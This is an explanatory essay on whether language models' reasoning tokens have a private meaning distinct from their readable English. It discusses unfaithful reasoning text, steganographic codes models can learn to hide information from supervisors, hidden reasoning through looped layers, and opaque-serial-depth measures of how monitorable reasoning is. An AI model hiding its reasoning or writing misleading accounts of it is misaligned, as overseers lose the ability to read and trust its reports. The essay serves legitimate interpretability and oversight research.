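# Do Reasoning Tokens Mean One Thing to the Reader and Another to the Model? The Dual-Semantics Claim

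## How a language model writes and rereads its reasoning

A language model is a program that takes a run of text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Since 2024 AI companies have offered models, usually called reasoning models, that write out some working before they answer, often at great length. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, includes a worked example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The reasoning follows Euclid's method of repeated division. The number 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21.

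A person who reads those lines takes "147" to mean the number 147 and assumes the model uses it that way too. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argued that the model interprets such symbols by a different semantic system from the reader's. The dispute is over whether real models do this.

### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, groups of digits, or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Suzuki and Wang, in *Probabilistic Language Models and Sampling*, describe this step as both the entry and the exit of the system, since the tokenizer also converts the model's output back into text. They teach byte pair encoding, a compromise between keeping sequences short and handling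 unknown words. Depending on the tokenizer, "1071" may be one token or several.

A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, and it yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "1071 = 2 × 462 +", a competent model would put nearly all of the probability on the token or tokens for 147 and spread the rest over everything else.

Something then has to pick one token from that distribution, and this step is called sampling. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a 2026 lecture, compares several ways of doing it on the opening words "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and the sentence comes out as a remark about the capital of France. Pure sampling draws from the whole distribution, unlikely tokens included, and the lecture's joke example ends in "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling draws only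 from the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total (90% in the lecture), which keeps some variety and cuts off the gravel. A further setting, the temperature *T*, controls how even the distribution is. If the network gives token *w* the score *s(w)*, then

*P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)*,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With *T* close to zero the top-scoring token wins almost every time, and a larger *T* brings the probabilities closer together. One practical consequence is that the same model can write different reasoning for the same question on two occasions, so a single example of reasoning is weak evidence about how a model generally works.

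Sampling produces one token. To get the next, the software appends that token to the text and runs the network on the longer text. Levy and colleagues write the loop as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where *S*₀ is the user's question, *S*ₖ is the text after *k* rounds, *M* is the model together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means "append". (They treat the random seed as part of the input, so that *M* gives the same output each time for the same input.) In practice the software stores some intermediate results from earlier rounds to save work. The loop runs many times: OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

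A model "rereads" its reasoning in the sense that every forward pass takes the text written so far as input. Suppose the model's own working on the divisor problem resembles the example. Once it has written "147", it can start the next line from that number without dividing 1071 by 462 again. Whether it does so is an empirical question that much of the research on reasoning tokens tries to answer. The model can also only add to the text. If it writes a wrong remainder, it cannot delete the mistake. It can only append a correction, and later passes then process both.

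### Inside one forward pass

The network is a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks after the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the usual arrangement, which Raschka describes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, tokens enter at the bottom as lists of numbers, and each layer transforms them with its own learned weights and passes the result to the layer above. The number of layers is part of the design, so a standard model applies the same number of steps to easy and hard tokens. Some models add steps by looping, which means using the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model Raschka uses as an example, sends its numbers through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that a new technique makes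 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveal less of its thinking. Raschka says the technique in that report is looping and thinks it highly likely that Astra uses it, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Looping matters here because it adds computation inside the stack, where intermediate results are not written out as tokens.

Between layers, the model holds one list of numbers for each token in the text. These lists are called hidden vectors because they are neither the input nor the output. A token's vector starts out the same wherever the token appears, and each layer adds its results to it. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) picture this as a stream running upward at each token. By the middle layers, the vector for "147" can encode more than the number, perhaps that 147 is a remainder or that it will be the next divisor. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities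 for the next token.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. The other main part, the feedforward network, works on one token at a time. For each token, attention computes a set of weights over the tokens before it and uses them to blend information from their vectors into that token's vector. In an example from a set of Rose-Hulman slides (2024), the vector for "it" at layer 6 draws most heavily on the layer 5 vector for "animal", the word "it" refers to. In the divisor problem, the position just before the next quotient could draw on "462" and "147" in the same way. Within a pass, the content of an earlier token can affect a later position only through attention, so attention is a natural place to look for the model's use of a reasoning token. But a heavy weight on "147" shows only that information came from that position, not whether it was the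 value 147 or something else the vector carried.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Reasoning tokens resemble human working because of training, not because the machinery requires it. The resemblance begins in pretraining, when developers train the network on a very large body of mostly human-written text. Vassar College's lecture *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) explains pretraining by comparison with older n-gram models, which assigned probabilities to sequences of words by counting short sequences in a corpus. A large language model learns these probabilities by repeatedly predicting the next word, with a small correction to its weights after each prediction. Textbooks and homework forums are full of solutions that set out steps before a result, and a network that predicts such text well has learned to continue it. Pretraining also initially ties each token to the way people use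 it, so that "therefore", for example, tends to come before a conclusion.

Researchers then found that prompting could get models to write out their working. Levy and colleagues cite three early papers. In 2021 Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate steps to what they called a scratchpad. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions before the question, which they called "chain-of-thought prompting", and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by just telling the model to think step by step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), this changed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first of a line of models trained to write out their working without a special prompt.

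That training is largely outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer and does not grade the reasoning before it. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the version used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the model makes a number of attempts at a problem and each attempt earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives an example with 15 attempts. The training rewards whichever are correct, and if all 15 are wrong, there is nothing to learn from. The method still seems to be current. Raschka describes GPT-6 Astra as a reasoning model of this kind, trained on rewards that software can verify.

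The reward applies to the whole attempt, so when an attempt succeeds, the update makes its reasoning tokens more likely in future as well as its answer tokens. An attempt that reaches 21 by Euclid's method and one that reaches it after three lines of irrelevant text both earn a reward of 1. Levy and colleagues emphasize that when training optimizes only the final answer, the only constraint on the reasoning tokens is that they should help to produce it.

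That statement is only about what training permits. The model starts reinforcement learning with writing habits learned from human text, and the reward doesn't favor a different way of writing unless it leads to more correct answers. Researchers have to measure how far training pushes models away from ordinary language.

### Tokens, text and explanation

Levy and colleagues use two terms for what a reasoning model writes before its answer. Reasoning tokens are the symbols, with no assumption about what they mean. Reasoning text is the same sequence as a person reads it, using the ordinary meaning of the English words. For example, the line "462 = 3 × 147 + 21" is a sequence of reasoning tokens, and it is reasoning text when read as a true statement about division. The claim that "the reasoning" caused the answer is normally justified only for the tokens, because they are what the next forward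 pass receives.

The model produces its reasoning and its answer by the same loop, but Levy and colleagues give two reasons for naming the reasoning separately. First, the reasoning looks like a second product, an account of how the model reached its answer, and people trust the answer more because of it. Second, the answer has to make sense to a user, while the reasoning only has to lead to the answer.

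*What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026), a programmer's look at how models format their output, shows how special marker tokens separate reasoning from the answer in gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One marker opens an "analysis" channel, where the model writes its working, and another opens the "final" channel for the answer. The reasoning between the markers is ordinary text from the same vocabulary as the answer, and a simple program sorts the two streams. Switching the reasoning off can be just as simple. In one program for running DeepSeek's models, the software writes the marker that closes the reasoning before the model has produced anything, and the model goes straight to its answer.

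Levy and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Reasoning text is plausible as an explanation if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it correctly reports the process that produced the answer. In the divisor problem, the text could be plausible without being faithful. Euclid's method is valid and every line of the example is true. But 1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, so a network could also arrive at 21 by picking out the shared factors 3 and 7, or by recalling the answer from its training data, and still write Euclid's lines. The proof would then be correct, but it would misreport how the network found the answer. A reader can't detect this by checking the arithmetic, because faithfulness depends on whether the text matches the computation, and the reader sees only the text.

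Levy and colleagues are not quite consistent about how unfaithful reasoning text is. In reviewing the experiments, they conclude that it is not *reliably* faithful, which means it could still often be faithful. Later they state without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. The experiments they cite, in which models leave out factors that influenced the answer or disregard details they wrote themselves, support the first wording better than the second. There is also reason to doubt that training makes reasoning faithful. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning may turn out to encourage faithful reasoning, but that "the chances are not very high".

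### What outsiders can see

Most users of the leading commercial models never see the reasoning tokens. OpenAI does not expose them but offers a summary on request. Google says in its guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models that it returns only summaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic now states that no setting returns the raw text, and on its recent models even the summary is off by default. The developer gets an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they cannot read, to send back with the next request.

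The four lines about 1071 and 462 are therefore a summary too, and Anthropic notes that such summaries are written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. A summarizer keeps the ordinary meaning of the words but replaces the words themselves. If the original tokens also helped the model that wrote them in some other way, through their exact wording or a use no reader would guess, the summary would be the wrong place to look for it.

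Outside researchers therefore work mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the network's weights so that anyone can run the models, record every token and inspect the hidden vectors. These include DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI's hosted models withhold. However, the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all accepted that negative findings about reasoning models, especially smaller open ones, may not apply to the newest commercial systems.

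## The claim that reasoning tokens have two meanings

Levy and colleagues introduced the dual-semantics claim in a conceptual paper in December 2025. They argue that the reader and the model interpret the same reasoning tokens using different semantic systems. They base this on how models generate text, an analogy and a toy calculation. They ran no new experiments but cite existing ones in support.

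### The whiteboard

Levy and colleagues begin by imagining a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered. Between resets, the person can read the board, think, and add one word, and this repeats until the solution is on the board. The person stands for the model, the words for the reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds for the limited computation in one forward pass.

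An outsider could misread the board in two ways. The solver might do several calculations in a round and write only the last result, so the board would leave work out. The solver might also use a private shorthand. In a shorter version of the paper for general readers, Levy and colleagues give the example of the word "CHECK". An observer would take it as a reminder to check the previous step, but to the solver it might mark the place to resume. For technical readers, they refine the analogy to have the solver reread the board from the top before each round and redo the thinking behind each word, which is closer to what the model does.

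The memory wipe makes a private shorthand harder to explain, because a code that the solver invented in the first ten seconds would be erased with everything else. The solver could use it again only by having known it before entering the room, by thinking of the same code every time, or by working it out from the board. What the solver knew on entering corresponds to the model's trained weights. So if a real model has a private code, training probably put it there, and the question is whether the training that companies use does this.

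### State and text

In computer science, a state is the information that a step-by-step process passes from one step to the next so that it can continue. Levy and colleagues contrast this with a log, which records what has happened. Different histories can lead to the same state. For example, a program running Euclid's method on 1071 and 462 needs only 147 and 21 to continue once it has found the remainder 21. It can discard the original numbers, and it would have reached the same state if it had started from 462 and 147.

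They prefer this description to the two usual metaphors. "Chain of thought" suggests that the text contains the whole reasoning process. "Scratchpad" suggests notes that supplement a person's memory, but in a model only the tokens carry over from one forward pass to the next.

Many symbols have more than one interpretation. "Apple" can mean a fruit or a company, and a program can treat the same bytes as a decimal number or a memory address. Levy and colleagues think reasoning tokens are a stranger case. They describe the tokens as a medium of communication for the reader and a working state for the model, "completely different kinds of entities" that happen to share the same symbols. A few lines later, they say that people interpret the tokens by one semantic system and the model interprets them "using an alternative semantic system". These claims differ, because a state that is not text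 may have no semantics to compare with English. The dual-semantics claim depends on the second one, that the tokens mean something to the model but not what they mean to a reader.

### The Catalan programs

To show how a state can mislead, Levy and colleagues replace the language model with a program that computes Catalan numbers, which answer many counting problems. According to OEIS's *Catalan numbers*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, one of these is the number of ways to bracket a row of letters in pairs. For four letters there are five ways. The sequence starts with *C*₀ = 1, and each later number depends on all the earlier ones:

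*C*ₙ = *C*₀*C*ₙ₋₁ + *C*₁*C*ₙ₋₂ + … + *C*ₙ₋₁*C*₀.

To find the sixth Catalan number, *C*₅, the program runs six times. Each run reads the numbers written so far, computes the next one and appends it. Here is the arithmetic, with the output of two variants alongside:

| Number | Calculation | Plain program writes | Two-per-run program writes | Plus-ten program writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
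| *C*₀ | starting value | 1 | | 11 |
| *C*₁ | 1×1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| *C*₂ | 1×1 + 1×1 | 2 | | 12 |
| *C*₃ | 1×2 + 1×1 + 2×1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| *C*₄ | 1×5 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 5×1 | 14 | | 24 |
| *C*₅ | 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 | 42 | 42 | 52 |

The plain program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42. But as Levy and colleagues point out, it would be odd to offer those numbers as an explanation of how the program computed it. The multiplications and additions happen inside each run and don't appear in the output.

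The output doesn't reveal the algorithm either. The OEIS entry also gives the formula (2*n*)!/(*n*!(*n*+1)!), which for *n* = 5 is 3,628,800 divided by 86,400, or 42. A program that used this formula would write the same six numbers, and it would only need to know how many were already on the page. Leonhard Euler used another formula in 1751, which multiplies the previous number by a simple fraction, so 42 is 14 times 3. A reader who has seen only the first five numbers can't even be sure that they are Catalan numbers. The number of ways to sort a set of objects into at most three groups also runs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 as the set grows, but the next value is 41, as OEIS's *Number of set partitions with at most 3 blocks* shows.

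Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that computes two numbers per run and writes only the second, so it needs three runs instead of six. They list the written values as 1, 2, 5, but the pairs are (1, 1), (2, 5) and (14, 42), so the program should write 1, 5, 42. On its last run it reads 1 and 5, recomputes the missing 1 and 2, and then computes 14 and 42. The error doesn't affect the argument, and the corrected values illustrate it better, because 14 enters the final sum twice but the program never writes it down.

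So far the programs have only left things out. When the two-per-run program writes 5, the 5 stands for 5. The plus-ten program instead adds 10 to every number before writing it. On its last run it reads 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, subtracts 10 from each, computes 42 and stores 52. Then it subtracts 10 again and reports 42 as the answer. It works as well as the plain program, but a reader who takes its written numbers literally will be wrong about all of them. Those numbers don't obey the Catalan rule either, since putting 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 into the formula gives 1,002, not 52.

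Levy and colleagues then extend the point from numbers to language. In the shorter version, they suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase could work as a marker for "branch point ahead" or as an instruction to store an assumption and verify it later.

### From "need not" to "does not"

The argument comes to four premises, although Levy and colleagues do not number them:

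1. Only the tokens pass from one step to the next.
2. What a state means to a process depends on how the process uses it.
3. That use need not match the ordinary meaning of the tokens.
4. In real models, it does not match.

Premise 1 comes from the loop that generates the text. Software caches some intermediate results between passes, but Levy and colleagues argue that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Premise 2 justifies saying that "24" means 14 to the plus-ten program, because the program subtracts 10 before doing anything else with the number. The same program also proves premise 3.

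Premise 4 does not follow from the other three, because the plain Catalan program satisfies those three and its 14 still means 14. Only its written numbers pass from run to run, their meaning to the program depends on how it uses them, and a programmer could have made it use a code. A language model could be like the plain program, like the plus-ten program, or like one in some places and the other elsewhere. We can't tell which by reasoning about states in general.

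Levy and colleagues move from suggesting that reasoning tokens could have a second meaning for the model to assuming that they do. When they introduce the plus-ten program, they write that reasoning tokens "may function" differently from the way people read them. By the end of the same passage they think it "likely" that real encodings are far more intricate than adding ten, which assumes that real encodings exist. In the next section they take it as given that the model has an alternative semantic system. They are more careful in places in the shorter version, where they allow that the sentence about reconsidering "might genuinely represent a self-check".

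A 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues supports the word "likely." They found that language models can pass on behavioral traits through hidden signals in data. This shows that models can respond to patterns people don't notice, but not that a model uses its own reasoning in that way.

Levy and colleagues also cite several experiments as evidence of a "semantic mismatch" between model and reader. In some, models disregard details of the text they have written. In others, models trained to produce irrelevant reasoning still give accurate answers. An earlier study by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg found that people fail to identify which parts of a reasoning text influenced which. None of this is direct evidence of a second meaning. If the model disregards a detail, that detail doesn't affect the answer, whatever it means. A model that answers accurately after irrelevant text could be using the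 text as a hidden code, but it could also not need the text. And readers could misjudge how the steps depend on each other even if the model used every word in its ordinary sense.

The closest support is a 2025 paper by Skaf and colleagues, which Levy and colleagues list as evidence of omission instead. It reports that models can learn steganographic reasoning, which hides information in innocent-looking text, when training supervises the reasoning itself. This resembles one motive that Levy and colleagues imagine for the solver at the whiteboard, who might adopt the plus-ten code because the instructions forbid writing the real numbers. The paper is evidence that a language model can learn a code under pressure to hide something, but outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't apply that pressure directly because it doesn't grade the reasoning.

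Levy and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt premise 4. They hypothesize that pretraining may bias a model toward reasoning in accordance with ordinary meaning. An elaborate code might go against the patterns the model learned in pretraining, or it might require extra computation. Even the plus-ten program has to subtract and add on every run, with no benefit. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, quotes a firmer version of the hypothesis, that the model's meanings should mimic human ones because this helps it predict human text. Redwood also accepts that reinforcement learning might shift how a model uses its outputs.

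### How strong a claim

The dual-semantics claim is true as a claim about what is possible in principle. The plus-ten program is a working example, so we can accept the claim without studying a language model. But this possibility doesn't show that any particular model uses tokens this way, so it gives no specific reason to stop reading "147" as 147.

One could also claim that some tokens in some present models have a function that differs from the ordinary meaning of the words. In the divisor problem, "147" could stand for 147 while a "wait" on the next line marks a branch point. A single well-documented case would be enough to support this claim. Researchers would have to show that the token changes the model's later computation and that the word's ordinary meaning doesn't account for the change. If such cases exist, reading the text is still useful but can miss some of what the tokens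 do.

The strongest version of the claim is that the mismatch is systematic. On this view, a model generally follows its own semantics, so reading the tokens as English is the wrong method. The phrase "an alternative semantic system" suggests this version, and so does the paper's advice to decode the tokens as state instead of reading them as text. This version needs much more evidence than one odd token, because a system implies some regularity, such as the plus-ten program's 24 standing for 14 every time. Levy and colleagues list among their open questions whether models use consistent encodings within a problem and across problems, so by their own account nobody has yet established the systematic version.

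One piece of their practical advice holds whether the dual-semantics claim is strong or weak. They write that the reasoning text can count as evidence for the answer if a reader checks every step and the logic is sound. The reader's confidence then comes from the checking and doesn't depend on what the model was doing.

### A second meaning or no meaning

Some people at AI companies treat the reasoning text as a mostly accurate account of how the model reasons. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the reasoning that OpenAI had released for its model's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. The magazine noted that OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts had rewritten using another model, rather than the original tokens. The correct result doesn't establish whether the model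 reasons the way the text describes either, since the plus-ten program also gets the right answer.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the ordinary reading of reasoning tokens without proposing another. They urge researchers to stop treating these tokens, which they call intermediate tokens, as thoughts, and to stop looking in them for meaning that a user could rely on. They argue that the tokens "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning", though they don't claim that the tokens can never be readable. Any meaning that does appear may be a coincidence, arising because the training data contained similar explanations. They make an exception for tool calls, in which a model sends a request to outside software such as a search engine. The software has to be able to process those tokens, so their meaning can't be private to the model.

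One of Kambhampati and colleagues' examples is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" in the middle of its working as if it had realized something. They object that a person says "aha" because of a change inside, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the previous one only by that extra token. This argument uses premise 1 again, and it does rule out a lasting inner change that later passes couldn't recover from the text. But the pass that produced "aha" may still have registered an error in the working, and the word, though only one token, may make a correction more likely in the passes that follow.

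To explain why the tokens help, they suggest treating them as additions to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task *T*, there may be some added text *PA* that makes a correct solution more likely:

*P*(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > *P*(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*)).

Here LLM(*x*) is what the model writes after the input *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves the task. The inequality doesn't require *PA* to make sense to anyone. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative, but they point to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are strings that no person can interpret. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared the model to someone who mumbles to jog their memory. Related words may help, but it barely matters which words the person uses as long as mumbling helps them remember something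 useful.

This view differs from the dual-semantics claim, as the Catalan programs show. If we change the plus-ten program's 24 to 25, the program reads it as 15 instead of 14 and writes 54 instead of 52. The effect follows a rule, and anyone who worked out the rule could read the state, so the numbers have a second meaning. But if we take the program with the factorial formula and replace the five numbers already on its page with five dots, it still computes 42. It only counts the marks to keep its place, so it makes no difference which number is written where.

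A prompt addition of the kind Kambhampati and colleagues describe might work like a password rather than like either program. Changing one letter of a password makes it fail, even though the letters don't stand for anything. So showing that a model's answer depends on a particular token doesn't show that the token has a meaning for the model.

The two groups interpret some of the same results differently. Kambhampati and colleagues found that models can solve mazes after training on reasoning that belongs to other mazes. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data may help the models, rather than the content of the reasoning. Levy and colleagues suggest that in cases like this the text "wasn't nonsense to the model" but a state written in a code that people couldn't read. Correct answers after apparent nonsense fit either account. To support the second account, researchers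 would have to find the code, or at least show that particular tokens carry particular information about the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their criticism to what users can read in the tokens. They don't object to research into how the tokens help the model, which would include such a search.

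## Reasoning tokens as the state of a computation

The first premise of the dual-semantics argument is that only the tokens pass from one step to the next. Levy and colleagues base it on the loop *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ), in which the right-hand side has no term for what happened inside the model *M* in earlier rounds.

Real software also keeps a key-value cache between rounds, which at first seems to contradict the premise. In each attention layer, the network converts the vector at every token into a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight later positions give that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The software stores both so that each new pass only has to process the newest token.

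The cache saves time but adds no information. In these models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first-layer vector at the fifth token therefore depends only on tokens one to five. The second-layer vector there depends on the first-layer vectors at positions one to five, so it too depends only on those five tokens, and the same holds for every later layer. Appending a sixth token doesn't change these vectors. If the software deleted the cache and reran the network on the whole text, it would get the same keys and values, apart from rounding.

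### Results that never become tokens

Every pass of a transformer has access to the vectors at all earlier positions, whether cached or recomputed, and those vectors can contain results that the model never wrote. The whiteboard analogy, in which the solver's memory resets every ten seconds, is misleading here because it suggests that whatever the solver doesn't write down is lost.

Suppose a three-layer network can do one division per layer, which is a generous assumption, and has written "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147", then a line break, then "So".

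1. At "147", layer 1 attends to "462", divides 462 by 147, and puts the remainder, 21, into the vector there.
2. At the line break, layer 2 attends to that vector, which holds both 147 and 21. It divides 147 by 21 and gets a remainder of 0.
3. At "So", layer 3 attends to the line break's vector, which holds 21 and 0, and makes "21" the most probable next token.

The text omits two divisions between 147 and the answer. The network did the first division two tokens before it needed the result.

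But each of these steps used a layer. Layer 3 is the last, so no later layer can use its result. If the problem needed one more division, the model would have to write a number down. The written token would then enter at the first layer, and all three layers could use it. A chain of unwritten results can never have more steps than the network has layers, however long the text becomes.

A token can matter because of what the network computes at its position, regardless of which token it is, so showing that a token matters does not establish that it has a second meaning. Suppose a researcher stopped later positions from attending to the line break and the answer came out wrong. The vector at that position contains 21 because of the tokens before it, and a comma might have served just as well, so the result would not show that the line break itself means 21. Filler tokens such as dots could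 help a model in the same way.

### How much one token can carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits. A hidden vector of 8,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 128,000 bits, as many as about 7,700 tokens. Redwood Research gives figures for Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight model from Google. Its vocabulary has 262,144 entries, which is 18 bits per token, and its vectors hold 1,152 sixteen-bit numbers, which is 18,432 bits, or 1,024 times as many. These are upper limits, and a network may use only a small part of its vectors' capacity.

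Tokens also usually carry much less information than their limit. A nearly certain token, such as the 147 after "1071 = 2 × 462 +", adds almost no information to the earlier text. With greedy decoding, the earlier text determines every token, so the reasoning contains no new information. It still contains computed results, such as a remainder, that later passes can use from layer 1 onward.

The same arithmetic limits one kind of private code. A model can hide information in normal-looking text only by choosing among wordings that would all pass as normal. It has such choices in a sentence like "let me check that again", but hardly any in the middle of a sum.

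### What is proved about intermediate tokens

Two papers from 2024 formalize the idea of finished work in theorems about what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute as its input gets longer.

Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. They assumed that the transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. If it has to answer without writing intermediate tokens, it can only solve problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. That class doesn't include deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. If the transformer can write *T* intermediate tokens first, and the size of its vectors can grow with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Roughly speaking, it works out one gate at a time and writes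 down each result.

Merrill and Sabharwal made somewhat different assumptions. They let the precision of the numbers grow with the logarithm of the input length, used an idealized form of attention, and slightly generalized the step that rescales vectors between layers. They found that the gain depends on how many tokens the transformer may write:

| Intermediate tokens, for input length *n* | What the transformer gains |
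| --- | --- |
| About log *n* | Very little |
| About *n* | It can do anything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do in one reading of the input |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | It can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gain in the second row also rests on standard conjectures about which problems shallow circuits can't solve.

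These theorems show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, so Levy and colleagues are right to cite them as results about "specific constructions". The theorems also don't support either side of the dispute over meaning. In the proofs, the tokens record gate values or the moves of an abstract machine, so they are fully the state of the computation. A reader with the circuit diagram could follow them, but the proofs would work equally well if the tokens were English words or arbitrary symbols.

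### Opaque serial depth

A model can chain together only a limited number of results without writing any down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a measure based on this limit. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest stretch of computation that passes through no readable token. If it is low, the model has to write some of its intermediate results into the text when a task needs many steps in sequence.

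Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by breaking the computation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and counting the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. They don't count layers because designs differ in what they call a layer. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. To add four numbers, for example, a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums, so the depth is two. Adding *n* numbers takes a depth of about log₂ *n*. The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the function, but excludes enormous circuits, because a giant table of precomputed answers could make any function look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, so published figures are upper bounds.

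For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and *D* numbers in each vector, the depth grows in proportion to

*L* × (log *T* + log *D*).

The bound depends most on the number of layers. For Gemma 3 27B, a larger model in the same family as Gemma3-1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*. This is 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20.

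Redwood Research gives a more exact formula for its own version of the measure:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *d* is the number of entries in a vector, *S* is the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Gemma3-1B has 26 layers, 1,152 entries and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood's detailed count for the model is 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490. The gap arises because they allow different things to count as one operation, so it only makes sense to compare depths that come from the same method.

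The measure's weak point is the word "readable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide what is readable, and suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens, or whether training pushed the tokens toward human language. Under Redwood's fixed rule, tokens count as readable if pretraining on human material gave them their initial meaning and developers haven't since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. The rule deliberately ignores whether reinforcement learning has garbled the text, so that a company can calculate the depth before training.

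Both versions therefore assume much of what the strongest dual-semantics claim denies. If a model wrote in a private code, its tokens wouldn't be readable, and the opaque stretch would run through all of them. For 1,000 tokens from Gemma 3 27B, the bound would rise from about 11,700 to nearly 12 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge, citing Levy and colleagues, that a readable token gives a snapshot of part of the state, not an account of the algorithm. Low opaque depth means that long calculations have to go through the tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can follow them there.

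### Tokens as program variables

If reasoning tokens are state, changing one should change what follows in a predictable way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They further trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on long multiplication and on finding the path through a grid of numbers with the largest total, moving only right or down. The standard method for the grid calculates the best total for each square from the best totals for the squares above and to the left. The model multiplied almost perfectly when it wrote intermediate steps, but without them it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers.

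First, they reduced the multiplication steps to numbers and symbols, removing words such as "carry", and trained the model on the result. It did as well as before or better. The words were unnecessary for this task, at least for a model that had learned to work without them.

Next, they had the model pass on each result as a vector instead of written digits. The vector had ten slots for each digit, with a 1 in the slot for the right value. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed. On the grid problems, where the vectors had to store larger numbers, it fell by 9% in one case. When the researchers packed two neighboring results into one vector, so that the model had to do up to three operations between steps instead of one, accuracy on the larger numbers dropped to almost zero. The model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so it needs its intermediate results close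 enough together.

The third experiment is the most important for the dual-semantics claim. In multiplying 8,493 by 7, the first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, and the final result is 59,451. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry from 2 to 4, which makes the second step 67. The model then wrote 59,471, the result a person would get after making that mistake, so in this case it used the token "4" as the number 4.

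The interventions failed more often in multiplication than in the grid problems. The most common reason was a shortcut. In one problem the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1. The next digit changed as expected, but the model then copied 7,967 as the result, so the digits it had written as working did not affect the result.

So the study supports describing tokens as state, and it also shows that tokens used this way can keep their ordinary meaning. The experiment with vectors shows that a model can use another code, but the researchers designed that code and trained the model on it. They also trained the model on the schoolbook method with ordinary digits, so it's not surprising that it used them in the ordinary way. We can't infer from either result what a large model does after reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer.

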